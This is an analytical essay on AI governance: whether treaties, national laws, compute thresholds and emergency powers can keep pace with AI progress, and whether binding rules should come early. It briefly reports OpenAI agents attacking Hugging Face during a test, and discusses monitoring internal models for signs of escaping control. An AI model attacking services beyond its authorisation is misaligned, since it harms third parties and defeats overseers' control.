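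The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, suggests that most governments want a binding agreement, though Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting one or being open to negotiating one.

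Those governments could go ahead without the military powers. In 1996, after the same convention had failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing countries to write a separate treaty, and they finished it in 14 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the countries where limits are least needed.

### What the pace implies

The convention's members can agree on a ban when they want one. In 1995 they prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. That ban took nearly three years to come into force. If members agreed on a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and it took as long to come into force, it would apply from 2031, about 18 years after the talks began. Baker describes a similar delay for nuclear energy, where more than ten years passed between the first UN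 discussions and the completion of the IAEA's statute.

At that speed, a worldwide treaty on frontier models would arrive many model generations too late. In 2026, AI models took only about eight months to go from beating the UK AI Security Institute's small test network to beating its hardest one. A binding rule that covers both the United States and China is more likely to come from a direct bargain between them, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban. The 1963 bargain came quickly only because both governments had just been badly frightened, and even then they had been discussing a ban for years and knew which tests they could detect. The United States and China have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

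## The objection that AI cannot be governed, or not in time

A worldwide treaty on frontier models would probably arrive late, but a national law could also be late, or might not reach the people it most needed to. One objection is that AI rules can't be enforced, because dangerous models will spread beyond the few companies a government can control. A separate objection is that a government could control those companies, but will start only after the worst harm. Someone can hold either view and still agree that legislatures will pass laws.

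### How cheap models catch up

The cost of matching any given model falls quickly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful. Together, these make each dollar spent on training about 3.9 times as effective every year. At that rate, if a model cost $100 million to train, another developer could match it for about $1.7 million three years later and about $110,000 after five years.

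A leading company can respond by spending more. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compare a leader, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold each year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both start with the same budget and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which depends on effective compute C:

Loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

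No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7. The leader's advantage therefore grows at first and then shrinks.

| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
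| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

In about 2017, $1,000 was enough for a leading model, so on these figures the advantage over a developer with $1,000 peaked around 2020. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three.

The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. By the slowest estimate Gundlach and colleagues found, the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can eventually afford the leading model. Their data up to May 2025 fit this fairly well, since cheap commercial models had nearly caught up with the best ones on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For training, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

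There are good reasons not to apply the result to every dangerous ability. Models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in a skill such as arithmetic, because very little text depends on it. Companies now also train models by letting them practise tasks, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for such training. Even a slight advantage may also decide a contest between an attacker and a defender.

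The result also depends on all developers having access to the same algorithms. If a leading company keeps its discoveries secret, a small developer's dollar will not go 3.9 times as far each year. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect today's dangerous abilities to become cheap than to expect small developers to catch up with the frontier.

Open-weight models spread abilities even faster, because a user pays nothing for training. The developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and still some months behind. These comparisons leave out models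 that companies have not released, so the leaders are probably further ahead than this.

### Why compute thresholds lose their grip

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws use training compute as a sign of danger, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. Compute is an imperfect sign but a useful one because, as Belfield argues, developers know in advance how much they plan to use, whereas they often find out what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. A threshold also spares small companies the cost of complying.

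Better algorithms undermine thresholds based on training compute. If they make each operation 2.8 times as useful every year, a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations about two years and three months later. Soon after that, an equally capable model would fall below the European threshold too. A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, and training thresholds don't cover that computation.

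Thresholds based on cost have the same problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model's final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and staff, but the base model also used only roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and the American thresholds.

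Regulators can change the threshold, but they have to decide what it is for. Belfield describes a threshold that rises over time so that it always covers only a few frontier systems. Models as dangerous as those that first worried legislators would then become exempt. Lowering the threshold each year would keep such models covered, but would eventually bring in universities and small companies. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may need to monitor far more systems or regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead. Controls on algorithms would be much more intrusive, since they could stop researchers from publishing ideas.

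### What governments gain by binding the first developers

Developing a new ability for the first time still takes huge data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. Belfield argues that regulators can therefore concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A data centre for such a training run would need about 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people, so a company could hardly hide it from its own government.

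Those who make this reply accept that copies will follow. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when a few large organisations are well ahead a "governance window". During this period, they argue, rules can be narrowly targeted and trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They also warn that the same few organisations could use the period to gain power.

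If open-weight models trail the leading closed models by three months to a year, defenders have roughly that long to prepare for each new ability. A software company that gets access to a strong hacking model on the day it is released could fix many of the worst flaws in its software before anyone can download an equally good model. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take years. It may also disappear if a spy steals a closed model's weights, so security rules for leading developers matter even to people who think open-weight models can't be controlled.

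The enforcement objection is therefore right about old abilities but mostly wrong about new ones. A law can delay a dangerous ability from becoming available to everyone, giving people time to prepare. But it can't prevent that indefinitely unless it also binds developers of open-weight models in other countries.

### Eighteen months of progress

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. People are also bad at anticipating steady exponential growth. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, but it continued at about 25% a year.

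Passing a law early doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because legislators may prepare for the wrong technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. A government that acts early on a bad guess may have to start again, and can end up too late just like one that waited.

Most provisions in the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after enactment. How much AI would change in that time depends on what one measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, timed skilled people on software tasks and then tested which tasks AI models could complete with a 50% success rate. The length of those tasks, in human working time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later data suggested that it had recently doubled closer to every four months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe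 and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. The models' efficiency with computing power had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The table's second column shows growth over SAFE's 18 months. The third shows growth over the 33 months from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to January 2029, when most of SAFE would take effect if Trump signed it in July 2027.

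| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 33 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | 26 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 300 times |
| 3 months | 64 times | 2,000 times |

Suppose that on the day the law passes, models can complete a task that takes a person eight hours. By the time the law's main measures begin, they could complete a task that takes about six working days at the seven-month pace, or more than four working weeks at the four-month pace. These are extrapolations, and a model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not necessarily 23 times as dangerous. But regulators would apply standards to models very different from the ones Congress had in mind.

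The 33-month figure may be optimistic, because it depends on Congress agreeing by mid-2027. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

### If AI speeds up its own development

The calculation above assumes a constant pace. If AI increasingly does the work of improving AI, each doubling could take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, growth over 18 months would be about 51-fold instead of 23-fold. If this pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would occur within 40 months. That is impossible in practice, but it shows how quickly a fixed timetable could become useless.

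The evidence on whether this has begun is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

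Both statements could be true. AI may be doing more of the research while the remaining problems get harder, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term to mean any help AI gives in building its successors, and such help need not produce runaway growth.

OpenAI's data are more worrying. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from the company's published record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, like the one behind the "meek models" result, would suggest a slowdown. The figures measure how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from AI rather than human researchers. If the improvement came from methods OpenAI hasn't shared, the leading models may be pulling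 ahead of cheaper ones. That would make the frontier easier to police for a while but leave legislators less time to act.

The evidence as a whole is a strong reason not to write a law that works only if AI progress stays on its old trend. It doesn't show that progress is about to outpace every government's ability to govern it.

### Acting faster than a statute

The quickest remedy is an emergency power that takes effect before the rest of the law. SAFE would give the commerce secretary such a power to halt a model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says it is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar power for imminent catastrophic risks, according to *frontier act section by section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

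An emergency power is only useful if officials know when to use it. Most of SAFE's other measures would still be 18 months away, so the secretary might have the authority to stop a model before government evaluators had the right to examine it. An order also comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government punished the company over a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries. But they concede that officials might need the same powers in a real emergency.

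A second remedy is to write rules that can change without a new statute. Congress could let an agency define "frontier model" and update it regularly. Congress could also pass if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for weapons skills. An agency can act faster than Congress, but it is less accountable to voters, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much power Congress can delegate.

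Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a more automatic system from bank regulation. After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta would similarly make AI developers adopt stronger safeguards as their models became riskier. One of his measures, effective compute-at-risk, is

compute × autonomy × reach

where autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. If a model used 10²⁶ operations and scored 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, the result would be 8 × 10²⁴. If the company then connected the model to many more systems and its reach rose to 0.5, the figure would rise fivefold without any new training. The company might then have to isolate the model from networks, limit its tools or arrange more audits.

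Mehta would also count the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. An hour with ordinary access to a model would count for a fifth as much as an hour with access to its weights. He describes these weightings as placeholders. A more serious weakness is that autonomy and reach are relative scores. If every company's models became more autonomous together, their scores would not rise, although the danger might. Mehta partly deals with this with triggers that tighten the controls immediately when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

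The third remedy is to build the government's capacity before anyone knows exactly which rules it will need. Winter and Bullock call this strategy "radical optionality". They think that a technology as powerful as the one they expect would "inevitably require some degree of government oversight", and that creating competent institutions takes years. Governments should therefore avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. Their proposals include:

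- compulsory reports to the government on frontier models;
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law;
- better-funded testing, starting with a permanent legal basis for CAISI;
- higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts, and a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

Some of these measures would cost companies very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The cost to governments would be higher. Winter and Bullock say Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times what its American counterpart, CAISI, receives, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

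The case for almost unlimited spending is too strong, because the same reasoning could justify nearly any expense with a small chance of helping with an enormous problem. Extra funding also wouldn't quickly increase the number of experts. But the basic idea is sound. If an agency already had its staff and tests in place, Congress might be able to cut an 18-month wait to six months. At a four-month doubling time, growth during the wait would fall from 23-fold to less than threefold.

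Preparation only helps if a government then acts. A well-staffed agency could see that a dangerous model would soon be built and still have no power to stop it.

### Models that nobody outside the company uses

Rules on release come too late to prevent harm from a model that its developer is still using internally. Mehta notes that companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and that this use is among the least regulated. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development, but in Mehta's view it leaves tools that a company never intends to sell largely outside formal regulation. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a check at the point of sale would not have stopped them.

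Strict rules on release could make this problem worse. A company that expects a long review may keep a model to itself and use it to develop the next one. Regulators would then learn little about the company's progress from its public products, which matters most if AI has begun to speed up AI research.

Several proposals now cover internal use. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed certain AI systems. SAFE also includes tests before internal deployment, but they would probably not begin until its 18-month period ended.

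Mehta's own plan is for internal models. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would tell a government office about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. The office would pass each report to a group of specialists with a response already planned, such as cutting off the model's network access. It could also notice when several companies had the same problem, which no single company would see. But CAISI has no power to demand such reports, so Mehta proposes to start with a voluntary pilot, which a company could choose not to join.

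Belfield would have the government step in even earlier. Developers would at first have to notify it before a frontier training run, and later submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run in advance. Such a rule would apply even if the company did not plan to release the model, but officials would have to judge the danger of a model that did not yet exist.

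## The objection that binding rules should wait

Some critics accept that governments could pass and enforce strict AI rules in time, but want them to wait until people know more about what AI does. Others argue that governments should write the rules now because rules are coming anyway.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that any government faces with a new technology. At first, the government can change the technology cheaply but doesn't know which changes are needed. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up. Rules based on that finding would have done nothing about smog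 or most road deaths.

People who want to wait stress how little is known early on, while people who want rules now stress the loss of control that comes later. Amodei used both arguments in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed laws would probably have created pointless duties and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency laws at first. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify compulsory testing and a government power to block models, similar to the way the FAA regulates aircraft.

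Which half of the dilemma matters more depends on how much a government learns by waiting, what goes wrong in the meantime, and whether it can correct an early mistake. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and prevents $4 billion of harm a year if it targets the right danger. Legislators have a 50% chance of choosing the right danger today, but in two years they will know which one it is.

| Policy | Expected net benefit, years 1–2 | Years 3–10 | Total |
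|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now and never correct it | $2 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait two years | 0 | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| Pass it now and correct it after two years | $2 billion | $24 billion | $26 billion |

Waiting is much better than a rule that nobody can correct, but slightly worse than one that legislators will correct. But if an early rule also cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster in the first two years by 1.5 percentage points, that reduction would be worth $15 billion, enough to make even the uncorrected rule better than waiting. People who agree on everything else can therefore still disagree about when to act because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

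Waiting also has to produce knowledge that a government will act on. Ritchie and colleagues describe how a British parliamentary committee decided in 2016 that further study should come before regulation. Another committee concluded in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Britain has since built one of the best government institutes for testing AI, but it still has no law on frontier models. A government that chooses to wait should say what evidence would lead it to regulate.

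### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against early restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but slowly. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to change how they work before those products have much effect. If AI spreads this way, governments will have time to see most harms develop.

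Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restricting people's freedom because of risks that may turn out to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. That figure reflected incomplete knowledge of the asteroid's path, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is similar uncertainty about whether an AI model will pursue its own goals with catastrophic results, and that research may resolve this uncertainty. But a mission to deflect an asteroid takes years to prepare, so a government might have to start before the measurements are complete.

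Some who think binding rules should wait would rather make society resilient, so that it suffers less when something goes wrong. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, such as licensing or a ban on open-weight models. If everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect every product built on them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

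Narayanan and Kapoor still support some binding rules, including transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which make up most of the state laws on frontier models. They also point out that rules can help a technology spread. For example, small drones became more common after the FAA set clear rules for them in 2016. Jotwell, a journal where law professors review recent scholarship, notes that their argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

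The argument about slow adoption is weakest for deliberate attacks, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI was normal and concluded that its dangers were not. They accepted that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time and that early testing could help defenders prepare. But they expected licensing to grow steadily more intrusive, because open-weight models were only months behind the most advanced ones. They preferred to pay people to find flaws in the software of schools and hospitals, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

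Another part of their case fit poorly with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months later. They had argued in 2025 that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, but these agents carried out the attack before any customer had trusted them with anything.

According to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He added that he was not losing sleep over that possibility. An August essay that he and Kapoor list in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* argued that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The TasteVal results in October, which showed models rapidly improving at choosing experiments, make that argument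 less reassuring. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that gradual early effects don't show that AI will resemble past technologies later.

### Permission, power and cost

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the free-market R Street Institute, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies without prior permission unless someone can show that serious harm is likely. A government that tries to prevent every bad outcome will also prevent many good ones, and nobody will know which inventions it lost. The history of encryption supports this view. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online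 banking.

Thierer allows an exception for threats of immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm, so the dispute is largely about whether frontier models qualify. There is a good case that an open-weight model with dangerous skills does, since its developer can't recall it. Thierer also proposed in 2024 that Congress pause new AI rules for a "learning period", and the House's ten-year moratorium of 2025 was similar. But forbidding state rules until 2035 would also have been an early decision made in ignorance, and Congress might have found it hard to reverse.

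Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, is more worried about power than about lost inventions. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a general-purpose model can't be made incapable of harm, just as a computer or pen can't. To guarantee safety, a regulator would have to limit the public to a restricted service instead of direct access to models. The few people with full access would then have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the government, and others would try to steal the models. Howard feared that a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. He would regulate risky uses of AI rather than its development.

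The main reply is that power can become concentrated without licences. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, and no law let an excluded company appeal. A licensing law could at least require reasons for a refusal. Amodei would let the government block models only over four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse) and would add protections against political favouritism. Those protections might not stop a determined president, so Howard's worry is a good reason to keep any licensing narrow. But Howard's distinction between development and use would leave a developer's own tests unregulated.

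Nuclear power is a common example of safety rules that went too far. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that American reactors became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s, while South Korea's became cheaper. American regulators often changed the requirements while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Operators also had to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it was already below the legal limits. Critics say this standard has no natural stopping point, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, operators can afford more precautions. Electricity companies burned coal instead, which kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution.

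Regulation was only part of the reason nuclear plants became expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, contributed more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. Some of that supervision was probably due to safety rules. But South Korea also regulated its reactors, and it saved money by building similar designs repeatedly.

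A change in the rules would usually cost an AI developer less than it would cost a reactor builder, because the developer can add a test without rebuilding a physical structure. The more relevant danger is a standard with no stopping point. A law that required models to be as safe as their developers could afford would become stricter as those companies got richer, whether or not their models became more dangerous. Legislators could avoid this by stating how much risk is acceptable.

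### If rules are coming, should governments write them now?

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, argued that society "will demand reassurance" that AI companies are keeping their promises. It warned that governments that delayed might end up with "knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing disasters. It urged them to pass narrow rules within 18 months that would make companies publish their safety policies and test results, let someone verify them, and encourage better policies. The 18 months ended in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. California and New York had passed transparency laws by then, but Congress had not.

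Even if binding rules are certain to come, the argument for writing them early holds only if laws written in a crisis would be worse than laws written earlier, the early laws would survive the crisis, and they would not make mistakes permanent.

Laws passed in a crisis are often bad, but not always. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later used one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on publishing bomb-making information online. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the law Congress eventually passed was much narrower and applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But the drug deaths of 1937 led Congress to strengthen a bill it had debated for five years.

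Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano argued that legislators had adopted proposals already in circulation, even though research gave little reason to expect several of them to work. If crises mostly put existing proposals into law, writing good AI bills now is very useful, but this doesn't show that Congress has to pass them before a crisis.

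Governments can also write poor rules late without a disaster. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare federal technology policy to software that engineers have patched so often that each new change is harder to make. The government never properly regulated the markets for data, cloud computing and search that AI depends on, and it now relies on laws written for other purposes. They propose that Congress rebuild the system around a new expert agency, which would be better than another patch but take longer.

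Passing a law early does little to prevent more rules from being made in a crisis. The United States had regulated civil nuclear power for decades before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, yet the regulator still added many requirements afterwards. An early law is more likely to help by creating institutions. In 1937 the FDA couldn't demand safety tests, but it already had inspectors who could search for the poisonous medicine. An AI agency with trained evaluators could similarly help Congress respond sensibly to a disaster.

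The third premise is the weakest. Barnett's example, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, was an early internet law, and its ban on breaking digital locks is still in force 28 years later. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, but each lasts only until the next review. When an exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapsed, Congress had to pass another law in 2014 to restore it. In 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for research into flaws in generative AI, partly because the researchers' main obstacles were AI companies' own restrictions rather than the act.

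The copyright law has lasted partly because film studios and other rights holders benefit from it and would fight a repeal. The controls on encryption were also an early mistake, but they cost software companies money, and those companies helped to get them removed. A bad AI rule would therefore be hardest to remove if some businesses profited from it, such as licensed developers or auditors whom every developer had to hire. Expiry dates make bad rules easier to remove. The section of the Patriot Act used to collect phone records lapsed in 2020 after several renewals, whereas the ban on breaking digital locks has no expiry date.

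Amodei himself has given a reason to doubt the third premise. He says that if Anthropic commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, items that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. This mistake would be harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy, because Congress rarely rewrites laws. That favors early rules that produce information and have to be renewed over early rules that lock in technical standards.

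But Amodei's own experience shows how hard it is to wait for the right moment. In June 2026 he thought it was too early for measures much stricter than FAA-style testing. In September he called for a slowdown across the frontier. A legislature that agreed with him in June would probably not have passed even a testing law by then.

### What calling governance inevitable does

A prediction that rules are inevitable may make them less likely by making supporters complacent, as Schubert's point about self-defeating optimism suggests. The confident predictions of a recombinant DNA law in 1977 didn't bring one about, though probably more because of disagreements in Congress than complacency.

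The prediction that binding rules are coming can also make companies comply early. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million now on a system for outside audits, or $5 million to build it in a hurry after a law passes. Building it now is cheaper on average if the chance of such a law is above 40%. Having paid, the developer has less reason to oppose the law and may want its rivals to face the same expense, which makes the law more likely. The prediction can also have the opposite effect if a company that expects strict rules spends more on lobbying against them or releases an open-weight model before they start.

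Calling rules inevitable can also make a political choice look like a fact. A lobbyist who tells a senator that regulation is coming anyway shifts the discussion from whether to regulate to which bill to choose, which helps anyone who already has a bill ready. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that governments must invest in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions" has a similar effect, because it leaves out the option of doing neither, which Congress has often taken.

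Critics more often object to claims that AI itself is inevitable. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, accuses Altman and Amodei of talking like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. Karpf writes that "[n]othing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks regulation changes which uses of a technology make money, and therefore how the technology develops.

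### Can AI and its governance both be inevitable?

People can believe without contradiction that nobody can stop AI progress and that governments will regulate AI. Governments have regulated cars for more than a century without stopping people from making better ones. But the reasons people give for thinking AI progress is unstoppable also limit the kind of governance they can expect.

If AI is unstoppable because rival countries will continue, each government will prefer rules that put little burden on its own developers, such as safety reports. If it is unstoppable because too many people can build powerful models, a law may bind the leading companies but not everyone who copies them. If it is too profitable to stop, companies will have plenty of money to fight strict rules. In each case, some binding law may still be very likely, but a strict limit on the pace of AI development is not.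 Anyone who says such a limit is inevitable cannot also claim that nobody can slow AI down.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, avoids the contradiction by making his claim conditional. He writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), that slowing AI would probably be good if it were possible, but that development will continue at great speed without a coordinated global slowdown. On this view, whether AI can be slowed depends partly on what governments agree to do. Amodei similarly rejects comparing AI development to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds.
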